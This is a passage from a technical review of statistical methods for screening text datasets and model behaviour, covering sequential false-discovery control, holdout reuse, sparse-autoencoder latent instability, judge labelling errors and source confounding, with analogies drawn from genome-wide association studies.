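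6. When the queries run out, it applies e-BH with K equal to the number of patterns tested.

K can now depend on luck. If a false pattern happens to do well, the search may keep testing it instead of trying new ones. K then tends to be small when a false pattern has a high total, and the proof of e-BH no longer works because it treats K as fixed. To prevent this, DISCO gives the model that chooses the patterns only a list of the earlier patterns, the number of batches each has had and the rough level of its total. Given this level, the exact total of a false pattern carries no further information about K.

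In the simplest version, where the chooser knows only whether a total has reached the maximum, the guarantee is

FDR ≤ α × A + K_max × H.

Here A is the largest expected total, after any allowed number of batches, of a false pattern that has stayed below the maximum. H is the probability that a false pattern reaches the maximum, and K_max is the largest possible number of patterns. For α = 0.05, up to 30 patterns, κ = 0.5 and a maximum of 200, A is about 1 and H is 0.00006, so the FDR is at most 0.052. With κ = 0.2 and a maximum of 50, the FDR is at most 0.12. In the main experiments, the team used a version of this bound calculated after each run, which holds unless a false pattern reached the maximum. They estimated the probability of that at about 3% on average.

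DISCO also requires that the distribution of p-values under the null hypothesis is known and that each output depends only on its own prompt. A model that does not change between queries meets the second condition.

The table shows the average results per run at a target FDR of 0.1. "Fixed K" is a similar search with K set to the largest possible number of patterns. The last method reports any pattern whose total reaches 10, with no correction for the number tested.

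| Method | Verified patterns, text | Estimated FDR, text | Verified patterns, images | Estimated FDR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator with a log | 4.0 | 0.27 | 3.5 | 0.53 |
| Investigator with a log, plus e-BH | 3.0 | 0.02 | 2.4 | 0.10 |
| Fixed K | 4.4 | 0.01 | 4.1 | 0.00 |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0.00 | 6.9 | 0.01 |
| No correction | 7.9 | 0.01 | 5.9 | 0.01 |

DISCO found over 60% more verified patterns than the search with a fixed K. In some of its runs, the chooser could see the outputs and exact totals, which weakened the guarantee. In the text tasks, these runs found fewer verified patterns than the restricted runs (5.3 compared with 8.9), so hiding the results did not seem to harm the search.

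The method without a correction did about as well as DISCO, probably because many of the patterns that the language models proposed were real. In a simulation where real patterns were rare, the uncorrected method exceeded the target FDR, while DISCO stayed below it. A search for unusual artifacts in training data is probably more like the simulation.

### Estimating the rate without ground truth

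The team tested each reported pattern again with 100 new queries, because nobody has a complete list of a model's true behaviours to check the findings against. They then estimated the FDR from the new p-values in two ways. The simpler estimate counts a pattern as false if its new p-value is above 0.05. This estimate will be too high if some real patterns are too weak to show up in 100 queries.

Their main estimate uses Storey's method and counts two false patterns for each p-value above 0.5. If three of ten patterns have p-values above 0.5, the estimated FDR is 60%. This estimate is too high when many patterns claim the opposite of the truth, because nearly all of those patterns, rather than half, have p-values above 0.5. For self-descriptions in a task about hedging words, it gave 100%, compared with 81% for the simpler estimate. On average, the two estimates mostly agreed.

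The investigating model also ran the second round of tests. If it systematically misjudged a certain kind of output, it could repeat the error and confirm a false pattern.

### Running out of documents

DISCO needs new outputs for every batch. A model can keep producing them as long as someone pays for the queries, but a corpus has a fixed number of documents. Madras and colleagues draw this distinction and leave the reuse of data as an open question.

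In a very large corpus, an auditor looking for common features can keep drawing unread documents for a long time. With rare features, the first look may use up all the evidence. For example, if an auditor divides 10,000 documents into 20 batches of 500, a pattern found in ten documents will appear in any one batch only about 40% of the time. When it does appear, it will usually be in a single document, which is far too little to test.

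One alternative is to set some documents aside as a holdout set and use them repeatedly, but this can make a useless classifier look accurate. Dwork and colleagues simulated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. They kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign and was large enough in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50%. An auditor would make the same mistake by keeping only the pairs that replicate in a holdout set and then using the same set to measure how well they predict a label.

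Their solution, Thresholdout, lets an analyst use the holdout set only through a program. The analyst asks for an average, such as the share of documents with a certain pair of features, and the program compares the training and holdout values. If they differ by less than a threshold plus random noise, it returns the training value. Otherwise it returns the holdout value plus noise and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. Because of the noise, the answers depend very little on any one holdout document, so the analyst cannot learn the set's quirks and fit hypotheses to them. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false result, although the simulation used less noise than the proof requires.

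The number of questions the program can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that the number of wrong training values grows more slowly than the square of that size. A screen could use that capacity, but the threshold in the simulation, 4 percentage points, was too large to catch errors about rare pairs. If a pair occurs in 0.1% of the training documents and in none of the holdout documents, the difference is far below the threshold, so the program would return the training value of 0.1%. Detecting such small differences would take millions of holdout documents. The proof also assumes that documents are independent, which pages from the same website are not.

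Blanc (2023) shows in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* that the added noise is not always necessary. Answers stay representative if each question uses only a random subsample of the data and each answer contains little information. A yes-or-no answer about a small random batch of documents fits this description much better than a language model's full written report on the batch.

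### Testing one hypothesis in several ways

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses e-values to test a single broad hypothesis. Its system, POPPER, has a language model work out what the data should look like if the hypothesis is false, and then tests these implications one after another. It multiplies the resulting e-values and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α.

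One hypothesis was that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. The first test had a p-value of 1, which reduced the total to 0.5, and the second had a p-value of 0.0088, which raised it to 2.67. The third produced no p-value. The fourth had a p-value of 0.00047 and brought the total to 30.8, above the 10 needed for an error rate of 10%.

To measure the error rate, the team shuffled columns of the data so that the null hypotheses were true. POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of the false hypotheses, compared with 17% to 31% for Fisher's older method of combining p-values. But POPPER's guarantee on the error rate depends on the language model choosing relevant tests and carrying them out correctly. With a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses in one set.

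Several of POPPER's assumptions would be hard to meet in an audit of text. One is that if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every smaller test is also true. Yet if Kilgarriff is right that no two features of language are exactly independent, a test for any difference at all will reject its null hypothesis given enough data, whether or not the main hypothesis is correct. Testing for a difference above a minimum size would help. POPPER also assumes that each e-value is valid given the data already used. Huang and colleagues had 22 tables of biological data from various sources for the ZAP70 example, whereas successive tests on one corpus may use the same documents. Finally, POPPER controls the error rate for only one hypothesis at a time, although its final totals are e-values and could be used as inputs to e-BH.

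The model that designs the tests must not have seen the data, so Huang and colleagues show it only the names and descriptions of the tables. Software has to enforce this separation, because code written by a language model may use the wrong data by accident. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) warns that p-values from such a mistake can be so low that no correction will help.

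Hiding the data during the search does not make the test independent if the model saw the data in training. Huang and colleagues' proof assumes the model did not see it, but public datasets and papers about them are likely to be in a language model's training data. A model that proposes "nobody" as an artifact in SNLI may have been trained on a paper that reports it, in which case testing the hypothesis on SNLI would reuse the data that suggested it.

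## Correlated, unstable and mislabelled features

Methods for limiting false findings take the features as given. This is reasonable in genetics, where a variant is a discrete difference in the DNA, chips read it with few errors, and its position on a chromosome lets geneticists trace a signal to a region. The latents in Jiang and colleagues' screen lack these advantages. Many overlap in meaning, and they have no natural order. A second SAE trained on the same data may not contain the same latents, and their descriptions can be wrong.

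### One artifact, hundreds of pairs

An SAE can have many latents for one concept. If 15 latents respond to Croatian text and 20 respond to emojis, frequent emojis in Croatian texts can produce 300 correlated pairs. The similarity filter does not prevent this, because it compares the two latents within a pair, not one pair with another. It would drop "Croatian" with "Slavic" but keep both "Croatian" with "emoji" and "Slavic" with "emoji". In the instruction data for Tulu-3, latents for maths, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts all co-occurred with latents for "hope" in the answers. These pairs came from a single phrase, "I hope it is correct", in the answers to maths problems.

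The number of pairs is therefore a poor guide to the number of patterns, which makes the FDR hard to interpret. Suppose a screen reports 1,000 pairs, of which 50 (5%) are false. If the 950 real pairs come from two patterns and the 50 false ones are separate coincidences, the list contains 52 patterns and 96% of them are false. If the real pairs instead come from 95 patterns and the false ones all come from one coincidence, only 1% of the patterns are false.

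False findings tend to come in groups. In one of Kanduri and colleagues' gene expression datasets with shuffled labels, the falsely flagged genes were much more correlated with one another than randomly chosen genes.

One remedy is to count groups of correlated findings instead of individual findings. In its simulations, *Analyzing Genome-Wide Association Studies with an FDR Controlling Modification of the Bayesian Information Criterion* (2014) counts all detected variants that closely correlate with one causal variant as a single true finding, and counts each group of correlated false findings once. But grouping pairs after running the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does not guarantee FDR control for the groups, as the example of the 52 patterns shows. To control the FDR for groups, an auditor should form them first and then test either one representative of each or a combined feature that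 is present whenever any latent in the group is active. Reducing 61,521 latents to 20,000 groups would also cut the number of tests from 1.89 billion to about 200 million.

Grouping is harder in an unlabelled screen than in genetics. Geneticists group variants by their correlation with one another, then test a different quantity, their association with a trait. In a co-occurrence screen, both redundancy and artifacts appear as latents that occur together. If Croatian and emojis always occur in the same documents, grouping latents by the documents they occur in would put both in one group and hide the artifact. Grouping latents that fire on the same tokens or have similar descriptions is safer.

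### Fine-mapping

Geneticists also need to know which variant in a region is responsible for a signal. *Genome-wide insights of shared genetic architecture between menstrual traits and bone mineral density* (2025) points out that the variant with the strongest signal is often not the causal one. Fine-mapping gives each variant in the region a probability of being causal, based on the strength of its association and its correlation with the others. A 95% credible set is the smallest set of variants whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. If four variants have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.16 and 0.04, the set contains the first three.

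*Genome-wide analysis implicates inner ear development in Ménière disease* (2026) used fine-mapping to search for causal variants. For most signals, the researchers included all variants within 500,000 DNA letters on either side of the strongest one. They estimated the correlations between variants from a public collection of genomes and allowed for up to ten causal signals per region. The review *From GWAS Signals to Molecular Mechanisms* (2026) notes that fine-mapping can still leave large credible sets where long stretches of DNA are inherited together.

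Something similar is possible for labelled text, and knockoffs already address a related question. But latents have no positions, so there is no equivalent of the 500,000 letters on either side. The relevant concept may also have no latent, and it may be meaningless to ask which of 15 latents for Croatian is the real cause of a pattern. The best an auditor can usually do is report the whole group and read the documents behind it.

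### Clusters of co-occurring latents

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom measured how often latents fire together in SAEs for two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. For each pair, they divided the number of tokens on which both latents fired by the number on which at least one did. They linked pairs that scored above a threshold, which they raised until no cluster had more than 200 latents. Most latents ended up in no cluster. Larger SAEs had less co-occurrence and smaller clusters.

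This is only partly reassuring for a screen of documents. The share of isolated latents depends on the threshold, and latents that fire on different words about the same topic can occur in the same document without ever firing on the same token. A larger SAE may also replace one broad latent with several specific ones, which would overlap less on each token but still create many pairs that fire in the same documents.

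In some clusters, a latent's meaning can also depend on the other latents. In Gemma, one latent fires on phrases like "some of" and another on phrases like "all of". Both fire on "many of", and as the first weakens and the second strengthens, the text shifts towards "almost all of". A screen that records only whether each latent fired would lose this distinction and treat "many of" as containing both "some of" and "all of".

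### Different seeds, different latents

A latent in one SAE may not exist in another, unlike a genetic variant, which two laboratories can both test. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values. They then paired the latents of two SAEs one-to-one so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall, once using the weights that detect a latent and once using the weights that rebuild the activations. A latent counted as shared if both methods gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7 on a scale where 1 means identical.

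Only 30% of latents were shared for an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for one with about 33,000 on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even across nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in an SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The 0.7 cutoff probably matters little, because most latents had either a close match or a poor one.

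Some of the unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar latent in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer, often non-English, words. The least frequently firing latents tended to have no counterpart, although the relationship was not simple. This matters for audits, which often look for rare patterns.

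Overlap fell as the number of latents grew and rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs that penalize large activations than for those that keep only the few largest. Earlier work on smaller SAEs of the first type had found more than 90% of latents shared. Jiang and colleagues' SAE has 65,536 latents, and they believe it is a variant of the second type, so another seed might well have given them a substantially different list of pairs.

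Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They propose that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, and that larger SAEs recover more of these, starting with the most common. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. Pairs of SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features.

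These results are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's if common features are stable and rare ones are not, but the two studies used different kinds of model, so they are only loosely comparable. Peng and colleagues note that no method can separate two features that always occur together in the training data. If someone trains an SAE on the dataset they want to audit, a perfect artifact might therefore end up as a single latent, and the screen would have no pair to find.

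*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) presents ConSDL, a method meant to make latents more consistent between training seeds. A standard SAE calculates its latents' activations in one step, whereas ConSDL searches for the few activations that best reconstruct each input. It also penalizes similar latents that are active together, which should reduce redundancy. On two vision and two language models, agreement between seeds was higher than the average for six existing methods, by 17.6% for the latents' directions and 35.9% for their activations.

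A method could make the same mistake every time, so consistency alone would not show that the latents are correct. To check this, Choi and colleagues built artificial data from known features. Methods that were more consistent between seeds also recovered the known features better, with a correlation of 0.90, and ConSDL recovered nearly all of them. But the artificial features occurred independently of one another, so the test does not show how well the method separates features that often occur together, which a co-occurrence screen requires.

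### Good scores for random networks

Researchers often judge an SAE by how well descriptions of its latents predict when those latents fire. In one common test, a language model gets a description and a text with some tokens highlighted, and decides whether the highlighting fits the latent. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to SAEs for the Pythia language models and for copies with randomized weights. In many settings the scores were similar, especially for the larger models. Scores were near chance only in a control where the same token had a different random representation each time it occurred.

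The likely reason is that a random network still gives each word a consistent representation, so an SAE can learn latents that respond to particular words. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks responded to only one or a few tokens, whereas latents from the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range.

This is less damaging for screening text than for research into how models work. A latent that fires reliably on "nobody" is a useful detector even if it comes from a random network. But a good score does not show that an SAE detects properties beyond single words, such as an academic tone. Heap and colleagues recommend random networks as a routine baseline. An auditor could repeat the screen with an SAE for a random network and check which patterns appear only with the SAE for the trained network.

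### Descriptions from ten examples

Jiang and colleagues based each latent's description on ten activating examples. If 5% of the texts that activate a latent concern something other than its main topic, the ten examples will include none of those texts about 60% of the time. Such texts may matter little in the chatbot conversations used to write the descriptions, but they could make up most of what activates the latent in another dataset.

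Paulo and Belrose used 40 examples to describe each latent. When a language model used the descriptions to predict whether latents would fire, the average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Only a quarter of descriptions scored above 0.8.

A larger model may not solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared SAEs for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, using fresh descriptions for each dataset. The larger model's latents agreed better with a judge on chatbot answers, but not on the Pile or on biology abstracts. The test included only latents active in more than 10% of the documents, so it did not cover rare features.

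### How a judge's errors change an association

A language model that checks the pairs will also make errors, and their effect depends on whether its errors about the two features are related. Suppose features A and B each occur in 1,000 of 10,000 documents. If the features are independent, about 100 documents contain both. If they are associated, the number might be 300.

Now suppose the judge misses each feature in 20% of the documents that contain it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that do not. If its errors on A and B are independent, the excess overlap shrinks by a factor of

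(0.80 − 0.05)² = 0.5625,

from 200 documents to about 113. If the features are truly unrelated, the excess remains zero.

Shared errors can make unrelated features look strongly associated. This happens, for example, if the judge is perfect except in a random 3% of documents, where it reports both features whatever the text contains.

| True relationship | Judge's errors | Reported documents per feature | Reported overlap | Expected overlap if independent | Odds ratio |
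|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated | None | 1,000 | 300 | 100 | 5.1 |
| Associated | Independent | 1,250 | 269 | 156 | 2.2 |
| Unrelated | None | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Unrelated | Independent | 1,250 | 156 | 156 | 1.0 |
| Unrelated | Shared | 1,270 | 397 | 161 | 4.1 |

The false association in the last row is almost as strong as the true one in the first. Adding documents would only lower the false association's p-value, because the errors are part of what the test measures.

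Jiang and colleagues' judge assessed many features in one reply, so its errors on different features could easily be correlated. It was also instructed to count a feature as present if the text "is related to the feature's concept", so it might count a vaguely religious comment as containing several different features. Judging each feature in a separate reply would help, but not if the same kinds of document, such as long or sarcastic ones, cause errors on two features. Two latents can also share errors before any judge is involved, for instance when the same rare token activates both.

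Even independent labelling errors can hide a perfect association between rare features. Suppose two features occur only in the same ten of 10,000 documents, which gives an NPMI of 1. If the judge misses 20% of cases and wrongly reports each feature in 1% of the other documents, it will report each feature about 108 times, and almost all of those reports will be wrong. The NPMI falls to about 0.26. A low NPMI calculated from a judge's labels is therefore weak evidence that two rare features are unrelated.

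### Checking a flagged pair

The easiest check is to describe both latents again, using texts from the dataset under audit. When Jiang and colleagues rewrote their descriptions using texts from the Pile and from chatbot conversations, their searches for documents with a given property improved on similar datasets. The examples for each latent should include documents where its partner is inactive. Otherwise, a latent for emojis might get a description that mentions Croatian because all ten examples were in Croatian.

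Repeating the screen with a second SAE, preferably for a different model, can show whether a pattern depends on one set of latents. The auditor should compare the patterns and the documents behind them, not individual latents. If each latent independently has a 30% chance of a counterpart in the second SAE, both latents in a pair will have counterparts only 9% of the time, so failing to find the pattern again is weak evidence against it. Finding it again is good evidence that it is not a quirk of one SAE. Neither result rules out a coincidence in the documents, because both SAEs process the same documents.

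The most direct check is to have people annotate some of the text. For rare features, it is better to read every document where either latent fired and a random sample of the rest, because a simple random sample of 200 documents out of 10,000 would contain on average only 0.2 of the ten that share a pair. Missed cases in the rest can change the result. If the sample contains 150 of the 9,950 remaining documents, each missed case found in it represents about 66 in the full set.

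Different people should annotate the two features, without knowing which pair the screen flagged. If one person marks both, an expectation that they go together could produce shared errors like the judge's. The annotations can also show whether the judge wrongly reports A more often in documents where it wrongly reports B. If it does not, and its error rates are the same across all kinds of documents, dividing the excess overlap by the shrinkage factor gives an estimate of the true excess. In the example, 113 divided by 0.5625 gives back about 200.

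## Confounding by source and how to adjust for it

Even when careful annotation confirms that two features occur together, it cannot show why. In the Pile, Jiang and colleagues traced the link between software and Q&A to StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They also found that biography latents co-occurred with category-label latents in Wikipedia articles that included their category labels. Both sites are major sources of text in the Pile.

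A large source can make two features associated across a whole dataset even if they are unrelated within every source. An auditor needs to recognize such cases because adding or removing documents from one source will change an association that comes only from the mix of sources, but will not get rid of one that also exists within each source.

### How two sources create an association

Suppose a dataset has 2,000 documents from site A, of which 80% contain questions and 70% are about software. Of the other 8,000 documents, 5% contain questions and 5% are about software. The two features are independent within each group.

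| | Documents | Questions | Software | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,400 | 1,120 | 1,120 |
| Elsewhere | 8,000 | 400 | 400 | 20 | 20 |
| Whole dataset | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,140 | 360 |

In the whole dataset, 1,140 documents have both features, more than three times as many as expected if the features were independent. The chi-squared statistic is nearly 2,600, and the odds ratio is 14.7, about twice that for negation and contradiction in MultiNLI. The NPMI is 0.53, a little below the threshold of 0.6 that Jiang and colleagues used for real data. If the features occurred in 1% of the other documents instead of 5%, the NPMI would be 0.69.

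The number of extra documents with both features is

excess = n × w × (1 − w) × d₁ × d₂,

where n is the number of documents, w is site A's share of them, and d₁ and d₂ are the differences between site A and the rest in how common each feature is. Here that is 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.65, or 780.

A source therefore creates an association only if it differs from the rest in both features. If site A had many questions but the same share of software as the rest, d₂ would be zero and so would the excess. If software were rarer there than in the rest, the association would be negative. With more than two sources, the excess is n times the covariance between the two features' rates across sources, with each source weighted by its size.

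More data of the same kind does not help, because the excess grows in proportion to n and the association becomes more significant. Controlling the false discovery rate does not help either, because the two features really are associated in the pooled data.

### Population stratification

In genetics, ancestry can be a confounder in the same way as site A. *Principal components analysis corrects for stratification in genome-wide association studies* (Price, Patterson and colleagues) describes a variant in the gene for lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. The variant's frequency ranges from 20% to 80% across European populations, and average height also varies among them. As a result, the variant was associated with height among European Americans, although it does not make people taller.

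Genomic control, an early remedy, assumes that stratification inflates the test statistics of all variants by the same factor, λ. Without stratification or variant effects, the median chi-squared statistic would be about 0.455. Researchers divide the actual median by 0.455 to estimate λ, then divide every statistic by λ. *A method to correct for population structure using a segregation model* points out that the result depends on which variants they use and can be too strict or too lenient.

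An auditor could estimate λ for a screen of text from randomly chosen pairs of features, but rare features would make the estimate useless. Two unrelated features that each occur in ten of 10,000 documents usually have no documents in common, which gives a chi-squared statistic of about 0.01. If most pairs were like this, λ would be about 0.02, and dividing by it would make every statistic about 45 times larger.

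Using only common features would avoid this problem, but a single factor still cannot suit every pair. In a screen of 1.89 billion pairs, a statistic must exceed about 44 to pass the Bonferroni threshold. Keeping the example pair below that threshold would require a λ of about 58, but a genuine association would then need an uncorrected statistic of nearly 2,600 to pass.

### Principal components

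In 2006, Price and colleagues proposed a correction that differs from variant to variant:

1. Find the few axes along which people's variants differ most (the principal components). In European data, one axis may run from the northwest to the southeast.
2. Use linear regression to subtract from each variant, and from the trait, whatever a person's position on these axes predicts.
3. Test whether the remainders are associated.

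They compared the two corrections in simulated studies with 500 cases and 500 controls, where 60% of the cases but 40% of the controls came from the first of two populations. The table shows how often each method reported an association at a threshold of 0.0001.

| Type of variant | No correction | Genomic control | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect, chosen at random | 0.08% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
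| No effect, frequency of 80% in one population and 20% in the other | 85% | 50% | 0.01% |
| Real effect | 51% | 30% | 49% |

Genomic control corrected too little for variants whose frequency differed greatly between the populations, and too much for variants with real effects. The same happened in a search for variants associated with the ability to digest milk as an adult, which used data from 488 European Americans. Four variants outside the chromosome with the lactase gene were significant, probably because of ancestry. One remained significant after genomic control (λ = 1.43), and none did after adjustment for principal components.

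To apply the method to text, an auditor can treat documents as people and latents as variants. In the example, one axis would probably separate site A from the rest, and subtracting what it predicts would remove most or all of the false association, even if the auditor didn't know which documents came from site A. But the main axes in a collection of text may also reflect topic, language or length, and subtracting those changes what is being tested. An axis can even reflect the artifact itself, if many latents respond to it.

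Confounding is harder to adjust for when features are rare. *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding* notes that adjusting for patterns in common variants does not remove the confounding of rare variants. Similarly, a website that supplied 20 of 10,000 documents would hardly affect the main axes of variation, but it could account for every document in which two rare latents occur together.

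Linear mixed models account for the genetic similarity between every pair of people, rather than only a few main axes. People with similar genomes tend to have similar traits, so a variant counts as associated only if it explains differences beyond this general resemblance. An auditor could similarly use the similarity between every pair of documents, which may capture small sites and shared templates that the main axes miss. For 10,000 documents, this means about 50 million similarities.

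### Real effects that look like stratification

The inflation factor λ can be well above 1 even without stratification. Thousands of variants have tiny real effects on a trait like height, and each one also raises the test statistics of the neighbouring variants it correlates with.

Geneticists use LD score regression to separate this from confounding. A variant's LD score measures how much it correlates with its neighbours. The higher the score, the more likely it is that the variant is linked to one with a real effect. Real effects should therefore make the chi-squared statistic rise with the LD score, while stratification should raise it equally for all variants:

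expected chi-squared statistic = 1 + confounding + slope × LD score

The intercept of a line fitted through the statistics, minus 1, estimates the confounding. For systolic blood pressure, *Genome-wide analysis in over 1 million individuals of European ancestry* reports a λ of 1.82 but an intercept of 1.23, and attributes most of the inflation to many small real effects.

A screen of text needs a way to distinguish confounding from real associations, because Kilgarriff's argument implies that small real associations will be everywhere. LD score regression probably can't do this. Text features often correlate because they are typical of the same source, so a feature that correlates with many others is also likely to be more exposed to confounding. The regression slope would then reflect both confounding and real associations.

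The assumption can fail in genetics too. Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019), in *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*, found that variants with high LD scores tend to differ more in frequency between populations. Stratification can therefore affect the slope as well as the intercept.

### Comparisons within families

Family studies avoid stratification by design. A parent has two copies of each chromosome and passes on a random mixture of the two. Once researchers take the parents' DNA into account, the variants a child inherits are unrelated to the family's ancestry or circumstances. *Mixed logistic regression in genome-wide association studies* calls family data an early and elegant solution, but hard to use because researchers had to recruit and genotype patients' relatives.

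Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (2025), in *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, used such data to check how well the usual corrections work. They estimated the direct effects of variants within families and compared them with ordinary estimates from the same people. The correlation between the two was significantly below 1 for 27 of 30 traits, including educational attainment, where it was 0.69. They could not calculate it for the other three traits.

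The ordinary estimates were already adjusted for principal components, so this is strong evidence that the adjustment leaves some confounding. Tan and colleagues think stratification is the most likely main cause, although people's tendency to choose partners like themselves also affects some estimates. Family studies are less precise because they use only about half of the genetic variation.

For text, the nearest equivalent of a family is a set of responses to one prompt or documents by one author. MultiNLI has this structure because each worker wrote a hypothesis for every label from the same premise. A worker who tended to use the word "nobody" would have used it under all three labels, so neither the worker's general style nor the subject of the premise can explain why contradictions contain more negation words.

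Comparing responses to the same prompt can leave little usable data. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts with two responses each, and an auditor wants to know whether lists are associated with apologies. A prompt is informative only if exactly one of its responses has a list and exactly one has an apology. If each feature differs between the two responses for 20% of prompts, and the features are independent, only about 40 prompts are informative.

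Most text also lacks the randomness that protects family studies from confounding. Someone might use long sentences and formal greetings at work, but neither in messages to friends. Comparing only this author's documents would still show an association between the two features, because the occasion affects both. In MultiNLI, the instructions fixed the labels before anyone wrote a hypothesis. To get similar protection elsewhere, researchers would have to assign a feature deliberately, for example by choosing at random which prompts ask for a list.

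### The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test

If the auditor knows where each document came from, the simplest approach is to look for the association within each source and combine the results. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test does this for 2×2 tables. Let nᵢ be the number of documents from source i, qᵢ and sᵢ the numbers with each feature, and aᵢ the number with both. Then

Eᵢ = qᵢ × sᵢ / nᵢ

Vᵢ = qᵢ × sᵢ × (nᵢ − qᵢ) × (nᵢ − sᵢ) / (nᵢ² × (nᵢ − 1))

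T = (sum of all aᵢ − Eᵢ)² / (sum of all Vᵢ).

Eᵢ and Vᵢ are the expected value and variance of the overlap in source i if the features are independent there. If the features are independent within every source, T follows approximately the same chi-squared distribution as the statistic for a single table.

In the example, the actual and expected overlaps are both 1,120 in site A and both 20 elsewhere, so T is zero. The test can still detect an association within the sources. If 1,150 documents in site A and 30 elsewhere had both features, the total excess would be 40, the variances would be about 67 and 18, and T would be 18.8, with a p-value of about 0.00001.

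Llinares-López and colleagues give a version of the formula with nᵢ³ in place of nᵢ² × (nᵢ − 1). This makes almost no difference for large sources, but it halves the variance for a source with two documents. An auditor who treats thousands of prompts or small websites as separate sources should use the version with nᵢ² × (nᵢ − 1).

A source contributes nothing to T if it has only one document or if all its documents share one of the features, because its expected overlap then always equals its actual overlap. Nearly every page on StackExchange is a question with answers, so the site provides almost no evidence on whether questions and software tend to occur together. That evidence has to come from other sources that contain both questions and other kinds of text.

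The test adds the differences before squaring them, so opposite associations in different sources can cancel out. If site A had 15 more documents with both features than expected and the other sources together had 15 fewer, T would be zero. Fisher's method, which combines the p-values from each source without regard to direction, would give a p-value of about 0.0003. An auditor should also look at the results for each source.

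### Searching for larger patterns

Calculating T for every pair of features is feasible because each calculation needs only a few sums per source. Combinations of many features are too numerous to check one by one, so searches for them rely on testability, the fact that some patterns are too rare to reach significance. With a single table, if a pattern is too rare to test, every more specific version of it is too, and the search can skip them all.

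This shortcut can fail with more than one source. Suppose a label applies to 10% of documents in one large source and 90% in another. A pattern found in ten documents from each source can have a T of at most about 56. A more specific pattern found only in the ten documents from the first source can reach about 90, if all ten have the label. A search that discarded the general pattern as untestable could therefore miss the specific one.

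FastCMH, an algorithm by Llinares-López and colleagues, instead calculates the highest T that any more specific pattern could reach, and skips those patterns only if that maximum is too low. They proved that T is highest when the specific pattern keeps either all or none of the general pattern's documents in each source. With 20 sources, that leaves about a million possibilities, but they also proved that checking about 40 is enough once the sources are in the right order.

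The team tested FastCMH on genetic data from thale cress, a plant biologists often study. They looked for stretches of DNA associated with three traits and grouped the plants into four clusters by geographic origin.

| Trait | Patterns found without adjustment | Patterns found with adjustment for origin |
|---|---|---|
| YEL | 1,069 | 73 |
| LY | 26 | 2 |
| LES | 20 | 8 |

Llinares-López and colleagues shuffled the plants' origins 150 times and repeated the analysis to see whether any division into four clusters would have had this effect. The reported p-values for the reductions range from 0.007 to 0.07. They conclude that FastCMH removed false findings. This is probably true of many of the patterns, but some may have been real. If a trait occurs mostly in plants from one region, adjusting for region leaves less evidence for detecting a real effect.

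### Shuffling within sources

The chi-squared approximation can be poor for rare features. A permutation test is more flexible. The auditor shuffles one of the two features only among documents from the same source, so each source keeps the same number of documents with that feature. The shuffled scores show what to expect if only the mix of sources connects the two features.

In the example, shuffling the whole dataset gives an average overlap of 360 documents, with a standard deviation of about 15, so the actual overlap of 1,140 seems impossible to explain by chance. Shuffling within each source gives an average of 1,140, with a standard deviation of about 9, so the actual overlap is exactly what the sources would produce. Shuffling within sources works with any score, including NPMI.

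A p-value from N shuffles cannot be lower than 1/(N + 1), so reaching the Bonferroni threshold for 1.89 billion pairs would take nearly 40 billion shuffles. A method that needs far fewer is to shuffle the whole table of features within sources, record the highest score among all pairs, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. Using the score that only 5% of these maxima exceed as the threshold controls the family-wise error rate. Dudbridge and Gusnanto found their threshold for the human genome in much the same way. NPMI would not work as the score, because in almost every shuffled table some pair of very rare features would score 1.

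The auditor also has to decide which features to keep together when shuffling. Shuffling every latent separately would break ordinary links, such as the one between "dog" and "pet", along with any artifact, and it would ignore the correlation between tests. For data with prompts and responses, such as the Tulu-3 instruction data, it is better to move whole responses between prompts from the same source. Each response then keeps all its features, and the shuffling removes only the connection between prompts and responses.

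If a site contains many near-copies of one page, or separate sections for programming and cooking, its documents are not interchangeable, and the p-values may be too low.

### Height in northern and southern Europe

From 2012, several teams of geneticists reported that height-increasing variants were more common in northern than in southern Europe. The difference seemed too large to come from chance changes in frequency, so they concluded that natural selection had favoured height in the north. Most of the teams relied on estimates from the GIANT consortium, which had combined 79 studies totalling 253,288 people. Each study had adjusted for principal components.

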